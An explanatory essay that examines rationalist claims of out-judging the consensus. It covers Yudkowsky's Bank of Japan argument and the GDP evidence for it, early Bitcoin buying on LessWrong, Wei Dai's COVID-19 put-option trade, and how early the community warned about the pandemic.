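# Rationalist claims of beating the consensus on Bitcoin, COVID-19 and the Bank of Japan

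## What is being claimed, and does the Bank of Japan example support it?

The rationalist community is a loose network of writers and readers who try to improve their reasoning and decisions. It formed around related blogs and LessWrong, a forum that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Its members read and argue about probability, cognitive biases and decision theory, and many of them fear that advanced AI could end in catastrophe. Their slogan "rationalists should win" comes from essays Yudkowsky wrote in the late 2000s. It means that good reasoning ought to lead to good results, so a person who keeps losing has made a mistake somewhere, even if their reasoning seems impeccable.

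Rationalists and their sympathisers point to three cases in which, they say, outsiders judged better than the consensus. Some rationalists took an early interest in Bitcoin. Some warned of COVID-19, or traded on it, before share prices crashed in early 2020. Yudkowsky criticised the Bank of Japan's monetary policy shortly before the bank changed it. "Consensus" can mean the view that most recognised experts or officials hold, or the view that market prices imply, and the two may conflict.

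People who cite these cases tend to conflate three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that an outsider can sometimes be right against the consensus, which hardly anyone denies and one good example is enough to prove. A much stronger claim is that members of this community are right more often than comparable people, such as other programmers or other well-educated amateur investors. Establishing that would require counting both groups' failures as well as their successes. The strongest claim is that the community's next contrarian view deserves trust, which also requires that whatever skill produced the earlier successes carries over to the new subject.

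Moving from one claim to the next always risks survivorship bias, which is the error of judging a method by its visible successes while its failures go unseen. If a thousand people each bet on a long shot, a few will win, and they are the ones who will later write about how they did it.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky built a general theory on the Bank of Japan case. In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the opening chapter of his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky (2017) recalls a paper in which he needed a growth rate for a fully developed economy. He left Japan out, explaining in a footnote that its monetary policy was "utterly deranged", meaning roughly that the central bank was not creating enough money. A friend he calls John asked how he could claim to know this. Japan had a shrinking and ageing population, few women in paid work and heavy regulation of its product markets, any of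 which might explain a slump. Macroeconomic data are sparse. Yudkowsky had also been badly wrong with contrarian claims before, for example when he endorsed the writer Gary Taubes's theories about the causes of obesity.

John did not think outsiders should defer as a general rule, but Yudkowsky had met many people who did. He calls their view modest epistemology, the idea that people should rarely trust their own judgment over that of experts or the majority. He quotes the software developer Hal Finney, who proposed following majority opinion by default and departing from it only for good reasons. On this view, the Bank of Japan was unlikely to be making a mistake obvious enough for a non-economist to see, because experienced economists ran it and trillions of dollars were at stake.

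Yudkowsky's answer starts from the efficient market hypothesis (EMH), the claim that prices already reflect public information, so nobody can reliably beat the market by using it. He accepts this almost entirely for the short-term relative prices of heavily traded shares. He argues that it holds there because thousands of clever people look for mispriced shares, any of them can trade on what they find, a correct guess makes them rich, and their trades push the price back to where it should be. None of this applies to a central bank. A single committee controls the supply of yen, and its members earn no bonus if the economy grows by another trillion dollars. An outsider who spots their error cannot overrule them or profit from it, because investors who also know the policy is bad have already marked down Japanese shares. The error can therefore stay visible for years without anybody missing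 an easy profit.

The argument is sound as far as it goes. It removes one reason to presume that the bank was right, but gives no reason to think it was wrong, and Yudkowsky concedes this when he writes that competence there would not have been surprising either. Bonuses are also not the only incentive. Central bankers gain prestige from a long boom, and politicians usually like easy money; by Yudkowsky's own account, Japanese governments had pressed for it and the bank refused. For a motive, one has to turn to *Frequently Asked Questions for Central Banks Undershooting Their Inflation Target*, a satirical dialogue that Yudkowsky first posted on Facebook. It portrays a central banker who grew up on tales of the heroes who defeated inflation and who feels dirty creating any. This is psychologically plausible, but he offers no evidence that it describes the governors in Tokyo.

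So the example depends heavily on what happened next. In the spring of 2013, less than a month after the exchange with John, the Bank of Japan got a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda. Under strong pressure from the new prime minister, Shinzo Abe, Kuroda set out to double the money supply by buying government bonds with newly created money. Yudkowsky reports that real GDP, the country's output adjusted for price changes, then grew by 2.3%, after previously trending downward. He concludes that the economy had been running that far below its capacity because it had too little money.

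### The official figures

Six years later, another LessWrong writer, Matthew Barnett, checked the data in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* (Barnett 2023). He found growth of about 2.0% in 2013, close to Yudkowsky's number, but no downward trend before it. Real GDP had been rising, apart from the drop in the global financial crisis, and he could not see a clear change in its path after Kuroda took over. Yudkowsky had referred his readers to a 2017 news article for an update, but Barnett points out that it contains no figures for real GDP. The article deals mainly with unemployment, and its one data series, the share of prime-age adults in the labour force, shows an effect that he thought rather weak.

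Yearly growth rates from Japan's Cabinet Office support Barnett, with a small correction. Besides 2008 and 2009, real GDP shrank in 1998 and 1999, during a banking crisis, and by 0.1% in 2011, the year of the great earthquake. It grew in every other year from 1995 to 2012. Growth averaged 1.7% a year from 2003 to 2007 and about 1.0% from 2013 to 2019. It was 1.5% in 2012, the last year before Kuroda. Too much else was going on for these figures to be good evidence about the effect of policy, but they don't show a falling trend that easy money reversed. Himino (2025), the Bank of Japan's deputy governor, gave business leaders an account similar to Barnett's in *Japan's Economy and Monetary Policy*, saying that real GDP had grown steadily since 2004 except during the financial crisis and the pandemic.

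The gap between 2.3% and 2.0% is too small to hold against anyone, because statisticians revise GDP figures for years afterwards. According to the Japan Economic Foundation, they doubled their estimate of 2015 growth, from 0.6% to 1.2%, when Japan adopted a newer accounting standard that treats research spending as investment.

Prices matter more, because the policy was meant to raise them. The bank had promised inflation of 2% within about two years. Ueda (2016), in *Abenomics after Four Years*, noted that the monetary base, the money the central bank itself creates, had almost tripled in three years while inflation excluding food and energy was 0.4%. Kazuo Ueda was then a professor at the University of Tokyo and is now the bank's governor. Barnett finds no sustained inflation until 2022 and attributes a brief jump in 2014 to a rise in the consumption tax. Inflation reached 4% around the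 end of 2022, largely because of import prices, as Himino acknowledges.

Barnett argues only that Yudkowsky repeatedly used this episode as proof that he could know better than experts, and got the proof wrong. Barnett does not say that the bank was wrong to create more money, and he has no strong disagreement with Scott Sumner, the economist from whom Yudkowsky took many of his views.

### Two lines of defence

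Sumner is the best-known advocate of market monetarism, the school that wants central banks to steer total spending in the economy and judge their policy by market forecasts. In a reply that another user copied into the discussion of Barnett's post, he called the figure of "trillions of dollars" excessive but maintained that Kuroda's policy had helped. He argued that nominal GDP, a measure of total spending, had grown faster. Share prices had risen as if investors expected more growth, and unemployment had fallen well below its level in the 2006 boom. Because growth in the working-age population had slowed sharply, he considered even matching the old growth rate an improvement. He added that the economy coped better with the 2014 tax rise than with the one in the 1990s. He thought Barnett had shown only that Yudkowsky might be wrong. Barnett roughly agreed, and thought a modest benefit over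 several years plausible.

The point about the workforce is good, and it means that an unchanged GDP trend doesn't prove Yudkowsky wrong. Sumner also notes that extra money does not raise output in the long run, so one should look for a temporary catch-up rather than permanently faster growth. The comparison of tax rises is weaker evidence because the earlier one was soon followed by the banking crisis. Unemployment is ambiguous too. In 2016 Ueda attributed the tight labour market to the shrinking population, and if he was right, unemployment would have fallen anyway. He confirmed that the yen fell and shares rose from late 2012 in anticipation of Kuroda's programme, but he observed that output and inflation fell short of what those movements had suggested. He attributed the rise in asset prices to lower interest rates and risk premiums.

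Other readers defended Yudkowsky by arguing that the bank never carried out his advice, since inflation hardly moved, and that the advice therefore remains untested. His dialogue for central bankers supports this reading. In it, he writes that if a bank creates money and prices do not rise, it has not created enough and should continue until markets expect the inflation it wants. Barnett answered that if the old policy had really been a multi-trillion-dollar mistake, even a partial correction should have had a large and visible effect.

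If the defenders are right that the bank never properly tried the remedy, though, the book can't also use the bank as confirmation that the remedy worked. Yudkowsky presented 2013 as the rare occasion when a government took the advice and everyone could see the outcome.

### What the easing achieved

The best-documented estimates come from the Bank of Japan, which published a review of 25 years of its own policy in December 2024. One of the studies behind it, by five staff economists (Haba, Izawa and colleagues, 2025), appeared as the working paper *Measuring Policy Effects since the Introduction of Quantitative and Qualitative Monetary Easing*. They estimated what interest rates and inflation expectations might have been without the measures taken from 2013 on, fed those paths into the bank's model of the economy, and compared the result with what happened. They estimate that the easing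 raised the level of real GDP by 1.3% to 1.8% on average over the ten years to mid-2023, and yearly inflation by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. Bloomberg's *Japan Stimulus Staved Off Years of Deflation, BOJ Study Says* (2024) describes a chart from the study in which prices fall from 2016 until about 2022 without the programme.

These numbers allow a rough check on the "trillions". Japan's economy produces about five trillion dollars a year, so a gain of 1.3% to 1.8% is worth 65 to 90 billion dollars a year, or less than one trillion over the decade. That covers only the effect of what the bank did, not what a bolder programme might have added or what tight policy before 2013 had cost. Ben Bernanke, later chairman of the US Federal Reserve, cited a forecast that Japanese output would be 4.6% below its potential at the end of 1999. Ten years of that gap would add up to more than two trillion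 dollars. Yudkowsky's figure is therefore not absurd, but it requires that the gap lasted, that monetary policy caused most of it, and that the bank had the means to close it, which the years after 2013 do little to support.

The estimates also come from the bank itself, whose research generally favours its past conduct, according to Bloomberg. Even so, the official verdict is lukewarm. Ueda (2024), in *Achievement of the 2 Percent Price Stability Target and Japan's Economy*, judged the overall effect positive so far but warned that side effects could still grow. In its review, the bank concedes that the easing was not effective enough to anchor inflation at 2%, according to the Reuters report *BOJ says unconventional policies cannot replace traditional rate policy* (Kihara and Yamazaki, 2024). Takahide Kiuchi, who sat on the bank's policy board for five years from 2012, is harsher. He voted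 against extra measures in December 2015, according to Adnkronos' *BOJ Bulldozes Massive Easing despite Little Yield in Late 2015* (2026). Kiuchi (2025) complains that the bank barely studied the side effects in its review. He also argues, much as John had suggested, that Japan's underlying trouble was weak productivity growth, which a central bank cannot fix.

Yudkowsky was probably right that Japan's earlier monetary policy was too tight, and easier money seems to have done the country some good. But he overstated the size of the effect, and the growth figures he cited as evidence do not confirm his claim.

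### Did an outsider beat the experts?

Yudkowsky did not discover even the part he got right, and he never claimed to. He says he read economics blogs and decided which bloggers to believe, above all Sumner, a professional economist. He also mentions that Bernanke had written papers on the bank's errors and that Nobel laureates had criticised it. The consensus he defied was the view of the bank's leadership. Academic opinion was divided, with eminent people on his side, and if he is right about share prices, market prices supported his view too.

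Yudkowsky can claim skill in choosing between experts, a useful skill that most people need at some point. He clearly understood the position he had chosen, since Sumner, writing on Econlib (2017), called the dialogue "probably the best single introduction" to market monetarism on any blog. But Sumner was praising a restatement of his own theory, so his praise is little evidence that Yudkowsky had chosen the right position.

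Yudkowsky calls the example "cherry-picked" and anticipates the objection that a government will adopt only the most respectable of his ideas. He replies that the episode still shows how badly a major institution can fail when able critics have explained the mistake in public. That may be true, but it is a claim about institutions, and it could hold even if neither he nor his readers were unusually good at telling good critics from bad ones. One reader of the chapter illustrated the problem with a hypothetical person who makes fifty policy proposals. Governments adopt ten, and eight of those turn out well, which looks like an excellent record, but any expert could have seen that thirty of the fifty were foolish. Yudkowsky gives no such tally for his own proposals, though he does admit that he was wrong about Taubes and that he lost a bet to John over how fast AI would improve.

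## Did Bitcoin and the COVID-19 trades beat the market?

Investments are easier to judge than advice to a central bank, because prices and dates are on record. The two that rationalists cite most are buying Bitcoin in 2011 and betting against American shares in February 2020. In both cases the consensus was a market price, and Yudkowsky's theory implies that outsiders are much less likely to beat a market than to judge better than the Bank of Japan.

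### Bitcoin on LessWrong

In late 2008 someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto published the design of Bitcoin, a digital currency that works without a bank. Scott Alexander (2018), in *A LessWrong Crypto Autopsy*, recalls the rationalist community's early connections to it. Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to LessWrong, was among the first people Nakamoto contacted. Hal Finney, whose argument for following majority opinion Yudkowsky quotes, was the first person besides Nakamoto to make a Bitcoin transaction.

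Most cryptographers who saw the proposal disliked it. The essayist Gwern, in *Bitcoin Is Worse Is Better* (2011), quotes Nick Szabo, who designed an earlier scheme called bit gold. Szabo could name only three people who had liked the general idea enough to pursue it before Nakamoto: himself, Dai and Finney. Nakamoto's paper cites Dai's proposal, b-money, though Dai doubts that it influenced Bitcoin. All three disagreed with most of their field and were right, but they had worked on digital money for years before LessWrong opened, so they did not get their foresight from reading it.

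Ordinary readers' response to the news is a better test. The first LessWrong post on Bitcoin appeared in early 2011, when a coin cost 91 cents. Gwern argued in the comments that a coin might be worth over $10,000 if Bitcoin became a world currency. Yudkowsky remembers Gwern giving a 0.5% chance to a price of $5,000. That chance alone would make a coin worth $25, about 27 times what it cost. Gwern saw this as a reason to mine coins, which means earning them by lending computing power to the network, and Dai replied that one could buy some instead. Readers gave Gwern's comment three points.

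Gwern also quoted the political blogger Mencius Moldbug, who recommended buying a few coins, but no more than ten, even if the chance of success were one in a million. Ten coins cost about $9 and were worth $116,000 when Alexander wrote in January 2018. Buying them was a good bet if the chance of that roughly 12,700-fold gain exceeded about 1 in 12,700. Alexander says most people in the discussion seemed to think the odds were good enough. Moldbug's one in a million was too low a threshold, since a coin would have to reach $910,000 for the bet to break even at those odds.

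The calculation leaves out the time and effort it took to buy Bitcoin. One commenter, who made about $500,000, needed five hours to learn how Bitcoin worked and several days to move the money. If an hour is worth $50, including those five hours raises the cost of ten coins from $9 to about $260, and the chance needed to break even rises to about 1 in 450, which is still low but no longer negligible.

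Buyers also had to keep their coins. One commenter lost ten bitcoins when the exchange Mt. Gox collapsed in 2014, another lost 200 to a hack, and a third sold ten for very little. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, received a gift of another cryptocurrency, Ripple, in 2014 and sold it for $500,000. According to a commenter, the gift would have been worth $50 million by early 2018.

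The size of the gain depends on the end date. Bitcoin fell to little more than $3,000 in December 2018, approached $69,000 in November 2021, dropped below $17,000 a year later and first passed $100,000 in December 2024. Anyone who still held ten coins from 2011 was far ahead on all of those dates, with between about $32,000 and more than $1 million. People who bought because of Alexander's essay were down about 70% within a year, but had more than eight times their money by the end of 2024 if they still held. One reader who bought other cryptocurrencies because of the essay later reported a loss.

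### Did rationalists do better than similar people?

Alexander cited a survey of readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex. Of those who had come to it from LessWrong, 15% had made more than $1,000 from cryptocurrency by December 2017, and 3% had made more than $100,000. Of all readers, 9% had made more than $1,000. He gave the community a C and himself an F. He thought readers had recognised a good bet but mostly hadn't made it. He had once looked up how to buy Bitcoin but didn't go ahead because it seemed like a lot of work.

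The blogger Jacob Falkovich objected that nobody can tell whether 15% is a lot without asking a matched group, such as people in Silicon Valley or readers of libertarian blogs. The 9% can't serve as that comparison, because readers of Slate Star Codex largely belong to the same circle. Alexander describes Bitcoin as an opportunity visible mainly to libertarian programmers who like odd ideas, and LessWrong had many of them whether or not its essays taught them anything. Other flaws in the survey bias the figure in both directions. Some respondents discovered LessWrong only after Bitcoin's cheapest years or had no savings then, which makes 15% more impressive. But Alexander counted gains in the month Bitcoin came close to $20,000, before it lost more than four fifths of its value.

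Yudkowsky thought Alexander was too hard on everyone. He pointed out that nearly all professional investors had stayed out of Bitcoin too, though they wanted money just as much. He asked what habit of thought would have made someone buy Bitcoin in 2011 and hold it without also drawing them into other long shots that promised 5,000-fold returns. Someone drawn into those, he argued, would have lost on three or four of them, become discouraged, and ignored Bitcoin when it came along.

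This argument excuses those who missed Bitcoin, but it also takes some credit away from those who bought it. If no sensible rule would have picked Bitcoin out beforehand, owning it is weak evidence that the owner followed one, though Yudkowsky adds that he isn't calling early buyers irrational. He also gives too much weight to professional investors. In early 2011 there were only about five million coins, worth some five million dollars in total, so no large fund could have invested a meaningful sum. At least one commenter took an interest in 2011 for a reason specific to Bitcoin. The economists and cryptographers who scoffed at it kept raising objections that Nakamoto's short paper had already answered, so they evidently hadn't read it. Checking whether critics have read what they criticise is a rule that can be used again.

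Another commenter calculated that a cautious investor with $100,000 in savings could have had $414,000 before tax by the end of 2017. The investor would have put 5% into Bitcoin in the spring of 2011, kept the rest in cash, and bought or sold Bitcoin every quarter to return to 5%. That is a return of about 23% a year, in a period when American share prices roughly doubled, and it didn't require skill in deciding when to sell. It is far less than a 12,700-fold gain because the investor sells some Bitcoin after each quarter in which the price rises.

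Scott Sumner, the economist Yudkowsky relied on for his view of Japan, said in a 2020 discussion on Econlib that Bitcoin had succeeded as an investment but not as money, and asked what exactly its early buyers had predicted. A reader answered that returns of 100 to 1,000 times could hardly be luck, and Sumner replied that one might say the same of a winning lottery number.

He has a point about Gwern and Moldbug, whose hopes rested on Bitcoin becoming a world currency. Still, they were right that a coin was too cheap for what it might become, and LessWrong readers had more than one chance to act on that. In January 2015, when a coin cost about $200, a post there urged people with a high tolerance for risk to buy, and the price rose more than fiftyfold in the next three years. LessWrong readers thus got good advice early, but nobody has measured whether they profited from it more than other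 programmers did.

### Wei Dai's put options

The COVID-19 trade that rationalists mention most is also Wei Dai's. He used put options, which give their owner the right to sell something at a fixed price, called the strike, by a set date. A put on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, pays out in cash. If the strike is 3,000 and the index is at 2,700 on the last day, the owner receives the 300-point difference. If the index is above 3,000, the owner gets nothing and loses the purchase price. The owner can also sell the option before then. Its price rises when the index falls, and also when traders expect bigger swings, which make a large payout more likely.

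Around 10 February 2020, Dai bought puts with a strike of 3,000 that expired on 17 April. The index was at about 3,350, so it had to fall by more than a tenth in under ten weeks to reach the strike. He reported on the trade in LessWrong's *Open & Welcome Thread* (2020). At first shares kept rising, which confused him, and at one point he was down 40%. The index reached its record close of 3,386 on 19 February and then fell quickly. His options were soon up 700%. He added a second batch with a lower strike, and at their peak in March the two positions were up 2,600% and 5,200%.

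Dai then held on too long. The index hit its low of 2,237 on 23 March, 34% below the record, and began to rise as the Federal Reserve and the US government announced huge rescue measures. He sold some options and exchanged many others for later-dated ones, which became almost worthless. He lost about 80% of his paper profits and ended up with about ten times his initial bet. The effect of such a return on a person's finances depends on the stake. A more experienced options trader in the same discussion advised risking 1% of one's account or less, and a tenfold return on 1% adds about a tenth to the account.

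Dai readily acknowledged that he had been lucky. Options were too cheap when he bought them, apparently because traders had got used to central banks rescuing shares in every downturn, and he hadn't known this. He could not have foreseen that Russia would refuse to join Saudi Arabia in cutting oil production, which deepened the crash. He also hadn't predicted that American health agencies would bungle their own tests and delay everyone else's. He considered himself lucky, too, to have lived in China and to have a father born in Wuhan, where the outbreak began. One reader reasonably disagreed with this last point, since background knowledge is part of what a forecaster brings to the job.

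When his options were worth eight times what he had paid, Dai inferred that market prices on 10 February had implied less than a 1 in 8 chance of an outcome that bad. He wrote that for him this was the "final nail in the coffin of EMH", the efficient market hypothesis. The arithmetic is correct. Suppose an option costs $1 and has a chance *p* of being worth $8. That possibility alone is worth 8*p* dollars, so if $1 was a fair price, *p* cannot be more than 1 in 8.

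But this also means that at fair prices an eightfold gain can happen as often as one time in eight. If that was the true chance, a trader who was certain to be right would be eight times as likely to get Dai's result as one relying on luck. Someone who had thought that one amateur in a hundred could beat the market would then raise the probability that Dai could to about 7%. The later peak is stronger evidence, because at fair prices an option reaches 27 times its cost at some point in its life at most one time in 27. The same reasoning would raise the probability to about 21%.

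These numbers hold only for someone who had picked out Dai beforehand. Everyone else heard of him because he won. Dai pointed this out himself. He had written "at least for me", and he said that others would be right to discount his trade. For comparison, the financial blogger Wolf Richter publicly bet against the whole American market on 30 December 2019 because he thought shares had risen too far, as he recounts in *My Conversation with MarketWatch About my Hair-Raising Contrarian Short Positions Taken Out* (Richter, 2020). The virus was not yet news when he placed the bet, but the crash proved him right anyway.

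One defender noted that Dai had also done very well from cryptocurrency and internet domain names. His success with Bitcoin should count as some evidence that he can beat the market, although it was in his own field. The domain was weidai.com, which he may well have wanted even if he hadn't seen it as an investment.

Other rationalists traded on a smaller scale, or not at all. Falkovich, who believed in efficient markets and hadn't actively traded a share in ten years, read a tweet of 17 February in which Yudkowsky asked how markets ought to respond to an obvious looming pandemic. After long thought, he sold 10% of his shares and bought respirators and beans. Even if he had bought back on the best possible day, the sale would have saved him only about 3.4% of his portfolio. Another LessWrong user bought shares in an American mask manufacturer in mid-January and sold most of them at about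 eight times the purchase price. Yudkowsky invested on 23 March, the day of the low, according to Sumner. Zvi Mowshowitz, a former trader and one of the community's most prolific writers on the pandemic, missed the crash. On 17 March he wrote that he regretted not selling everything and going short (betting on a fall). He had not expected things to get so bad, and he had promised himself years earlier to stop trading.

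### Were share prices wrong in February?

These traders' profits look like a problem for the EMH if they had only public information, which share prices should already have reflected. Sumner wrote on Econlib in April 2020 that people should now believe in the EMH less, "but only a little bit". He had noticed on 5 February that share prices seemed inconsistent with the pandemic that many infectious disease experts were predicting, and had leaned towards trusting the prices. People who bet on a crash were therefore siding with the experts' consensus against the market's. Sumner admitted that he had been wrong, but he did not think he had been foolish, because SARS had done little damage outside Asia, China was bringing its own epidemic under control, and the United States had only 15 known cases on 20 February. Above all, he could not see how to use the lesson. Investors might just as easily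 overreact next time, and he knew of no way to tell when well-informed people see further than the market and when they only believe they do.

Alexander had gone further and suggested that the EMH might be the real victim of the coronavirus. In an essay that spring he wrote that the stock market had peaked on 12 February, dipped mildly from the 20th, and begun to plummet only in mid-March, when the media also recognised the danger. The finance writer Richard Meadows disputed this chronology. The Dow Jones index peaked on 12 February, as Morningstar's *Almost nobody knew* confirms, but the S&P 500 peaked a week later. By 28 February the S&P 500 had lost 13%, and headlines blamed the virus. By 16 March it was down almost 30%, so most of the fall had happened by the time Alexander said it began. The LessWrong post *My stumble on COVID-19* links the sell-off to the growth of confirmed cases outside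 China from about 21 February. The virus had reached Europe and the United States weeks earlier, but the outbreaks in Italy and Iran now showed that other countries were failing to contain it. This is roughly when one would expect reasonable investors to change their minds.

Alexander answered that the February drop was still small. In early March the index recovered to within 8% of its record, and it had lost 7% in May 2019 over a tweet by Donald Trump. He argued more convincingly that whether investors misjudged the virus depends on which later price one takes to be correct. If the March low was right, they had badly underestimated the virus in February, but if the higher prices of the following months were right, they had judged it about correctly in February and panicked in March. He then conceded that Meadows had turned out to be correct about the EMH. Fortune (2021) reports that the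 S&P 500 was setting new records by 18 August, so an investor who held the index throughout lost nothing.

That recovery owed a great deal to the rescue measures, so it doesn't show that the February prices were sensible. But investors in February could have guessed that governments would step in, and anyone betting on a long slump had to allow for that. A company's value also depends on decades of profits, so even a terrible year should reduce it only modestly. On that reasoning, investors saw the danger but reacted a week or two late, a mistake that a quick trader could exploit.

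Meadows argued that nobody should expect to beat the market without some special advantage, and that a single good trade proves very little. To be convinced, he would want to see great wealth from trading, or a complete record of someone's returns, bad trades included, compared with an investment of similar risk. No rationalist has published such a record for the people who traded in 2020. Alexander had said that he knew the traders well and that they were the kind of people he would expect to beat the market if anyone could, but he agreed that this should not persuade strangers. The *Morningstar* columnist's friends insisted that informed observers knew by mid-February that lockdowns would wreck the economy, and the column dryly remarks that apparently none of those observers owned any shares.

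Later in 2020 the dispute turned to Dai's lost profits. A critic complained that Yudkowsky had publicised the trade while it was rising but never reported how it ended. Dai replied that Yudkowsky had written about a sevenfold gain, which was less than the final one. Another reader thought the fall in Dai's gain from 50 times to 10 times looked like gambling and showed that Dai's decisions weren't consistently good. Dai answered that he knew someone who had made the opposite mistake and sold too early. He concluded that it is possible to beat the market without knowing exactly when to sell.

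Dai is right that he needn't apologize for a tenfold return, and it would be unreasonable to measure it against the peak. But keeping his remaining options in late March was also a forecast. He thought investors were too optimistic about the epidemic, as he had in February, but this time stock prices kept rising for months.

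## Did rationalists see COVID-19 coming before officials, the press and the public?

Few rationalists traded on the virus, so the community's reputation for foreseeing the pandemic depends mostly on its warnings. A person can be early in forecasting a disaster, warning others or preparing for it, and can be earlier than the general public but later than specialists.

Defenders of the community usually point to *Seeing the Smoke*, an essay by Jacob Falkovich (2020), the blogger who sold a tenth of his shares that February. It describes a 1960s psychology experiment in which people sitting alone in a room that filled with smoke soon left, but most stayed if two others in the room seemed unconcerned. Falkovich thought Americans were likewise waiting for permission to take the virus seriously, and he gave his readers that permission. He told them to learn the symptoms, buy a month's supply of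 food and disinfectant wipes for about $100, and decide in advance what would make them stay at home. He credited "Rationality" with teaching people to react to smoke, and called the virus the best test since Bitcoin of whether rationalists do much better than common sense.

He published the essay on his blog on 27 February 2020 and on LessWrong a day later. The table shows what else happened in those weeks. Matthew Barnett, who later checked Yudkowsky's figures for Japan, posted his warning on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who want to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, many of whom are also rationalists. The CDC is the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

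| 2020 | Rationalists and effective altruists | Officials, press and public |
|---|---|---|
| 24–28 January | Barnett puts the chance of more than 50 million deaths within a year above 2% (26th) | 37% of Americans are "very concerned" about the virus spreading in the US (24th–26th); the CDC warns against travel to China (28th) |
| 31 January – 5 February | A LessWrong user posts notes on washing hands (5th) | The US declares a public health emergency (31st); the New York Times reports that leading experts expect a pandemic (2nd) |
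| 10–17 February | Wei Dai buys put options (10th); LessWrong users discuss lasting disability (11th); Yudkowsky asks how markets should respond to a looming pandemic (17th) | Santa Clara County in Silicon Valley declares a health emergency (10th); Vox mocks worried technology workers (13th) |
| 24–26 February | LessWrong users discuss when to cancel a workshop (25th) | Shares fall sharply (24th); the CDC warns of severe disruption and San Francisco declares an emergency (25th); Canada's health minister advises people to stockpile food and medicine (26th) |
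| 27 February – 2 March | Falkovich publishes his essay (27th); Zvi Mowshowitz writes his first post on the virus (2nd) | Shoppers empty shelves in Oregon, California and Seattle |
| 4–13 March | Mowshowitz writes about school closures (13th) | California declares an emergency (4th); Italy locks down (10th); the World Health Organization (WHO) declares a pandemic (11th); the US declares a national emergency (13th) |

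### The case that it is a myth

In December 2025 the critic Yarrow Bouchard went through these dates and called the story that LessWrong was early "a complete myth". Falkovich's essay reached LessWrong three days after the CDC's warning of 25 February and two days after the Canadian minister's advice, yet he wrote as if hardly anyone else were telling people to prepare.

Earlier posts on the forum were few and mild. In January a self-described prepper recommended vitamins, among other things. On 25 February someone asked when the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches the community's methods, should cancel a workshop. The top answer cited the CDC and suggested waiting for confirmed spread in the United States and the first school closures.

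LessWrong users had reached similar conclusions years earlier. In a review posted under *Seeing the Smoke*, the user DirectedEvolution compared the essay with the New York Times's coverage in February. The newspaper ran 85 articles on the virus in the first week. The reviewer thought two of them really mattered, one on whether people without symptoms could spread the virus and the other, on 2 February, reporting that experts expected a pandemic. Both were easy to miss among the human-interest stories and case counts. By the last week of the month, many articles acknowledged that the virus was established in the United States. The reviewer concluded that Falkovich had been roughly in step with the newspaper, and was "seeing the fire and choking on the smoke" more than seeing smoke. The reviewer still found the essay useful because it told members of the group what they should do.

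An earlier review, which Bouchard attributes to the same user, counted six posts up to 20 February, including Barnett's, and about four new ones a day after 27 February. The reviewer dated the crash in share prices to 20 February and inferred that the forum had lagged behind the market by about a week.

Readers made two good objections. First, the S&P 500 was still close to its recent level on 21 February and did not drop sharply until the 24th, which cuts the lag to about three days. Second, the number of posts is a poor measure, because even if LessWrong had published a perfect survival guide on 11 February, most of its posts would still have come later, when everybody had questions.

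Barnett's post is a better counterexample to Bouchard than anything Falkovich wrote. It appeared a week before the New York Times report and gave a 2% chance of 50 million deaths, which amounts to a million expected deaths. His estimate matched the one on Metaculus, a website where volunteers post probabilities for future events. Bouchard answers that any large group will include a few people who worried in January. That is true, and Barnett's warning didn't lead to many others. As a source of public warnings, LessWrong was no earlier than the CDC or a carefully read newspaper.

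Bouchard's conclusion is also more modest than the word "myth" suggests. Bouchard thinks the forum was at most a week behind, admits the evidence isn't rigorous, and mainly argues that nobody has shown the forum was ahead.

### Were they ahead of the public?

Rationalists look better when compared with the general public, though the evidence is limited. Besides the 37% of Americans who were very concerned in late January, 16% of Canadians told the polling company Ipsos that the virus threatened them or their family. Bouchard asks whether a larger share of LessWrong users were worried at the time, which is unknown because nobody polled them.

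Defenders reply that people can tell a pollster they are concerned without acting on it. Americans in the same poll also expressed surprisingly high concern about Ebola and Zika, though less than about the new virus, and presumably few of them were stocking up against either. One LessWrong reader in Massachusetts recalled being certain, weeks before any friends or colleagues, that daily life was about to change. A few days before schools closed, a close relative of the reader insisted that they could not possibly do so. Bouchard answers that tens of millions of North Americans could tell such a story. Alarm spread gradually from mid-January to mid-March, so at any moment many people were much more worried than many others.

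Some rationalists prepared without posting about it. One commenter began early and alarmed a friend, who then helped others prepare. The commenter wrote nothing in public because it felt like a list of chores rather than a discovery. Residents of shared houses passed draft plans around privately. At a meetup in Berlin on 16 February, a speaker used preparing for the virus as an example of applied rationality. Another person had heard second-hand that some rationalists chose in advance who they wanted to be locked down with.

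These accounts are open to survivorship bias, since people who did nothing had no reason to write in. The agreement of Gregory Lewis, a biological risk researcher trained in medicine and public health, is more telling because he was one of the effective altruists' harshest critics. In April 2020 he told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity in the movement, that many of the effective altruists he knew had been "comfortably ahead of the curve" compared with most people, especially non-experts. He said again in 2025 that he was pretty sure both effective altruists and rationalists had an edge over the general population.

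It is still unclear where the edge came from. As with Bitcoin, nobody has compared LessWrong readers with a matched group, such as the Berkeley computer science students Bouchard suggests. Many readers of the forum also lived near San Francisco, where local officials acted early. One LessWrong user found the forum about as useful for early warning as talking with Chinese-American colleagues at lunch.

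The claim that rationalists were ahead of the press is easier to support, but only if one selects certain articles. In the second week of February, the New York Times printed an opinion piece by the psychologist David DeSteno, who advised readers to trust experts rather than try to think more carefully. In early March, according to one defender, the television presenter Anderson Cooper was still saying that flu was the bigger killer. But in the New York Times report of 2 February, Thomas Frieden, a former head of the CDC, had said containment was increasingly unlikely.

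### Did they forecast better than the experts?

Frieden's remark shows why it is much harder for rationalists to claim they beat infectious disease experts. Even Falkovich's account of the official failure includes one such expert, a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), who explained in early February why hospitals could not legally test for the virus.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *On "armchair epidemiology"* (2020) that he should have told a friend to ignore official statements about the virus and listen to contrarians, a lesson that many rationalists welcomed. When she asked him about the virus on 4 February, he had replied that ordinary flu was the greater risk. By the end of March both of her parents were ill with COVID-19. Aaronson listed eight contrarians. Only three of them, Yudkowsky, Sarah Constantin and the economist Robin Hanson, have close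 ties to the rationalist community, and another, Nicholas Christakis, is a physician. A reader, David Karger, objected that one would also have to count the supposedly unreliable people who had been wrong. Aaronson agreed that they should lose credit, but he did not count them.

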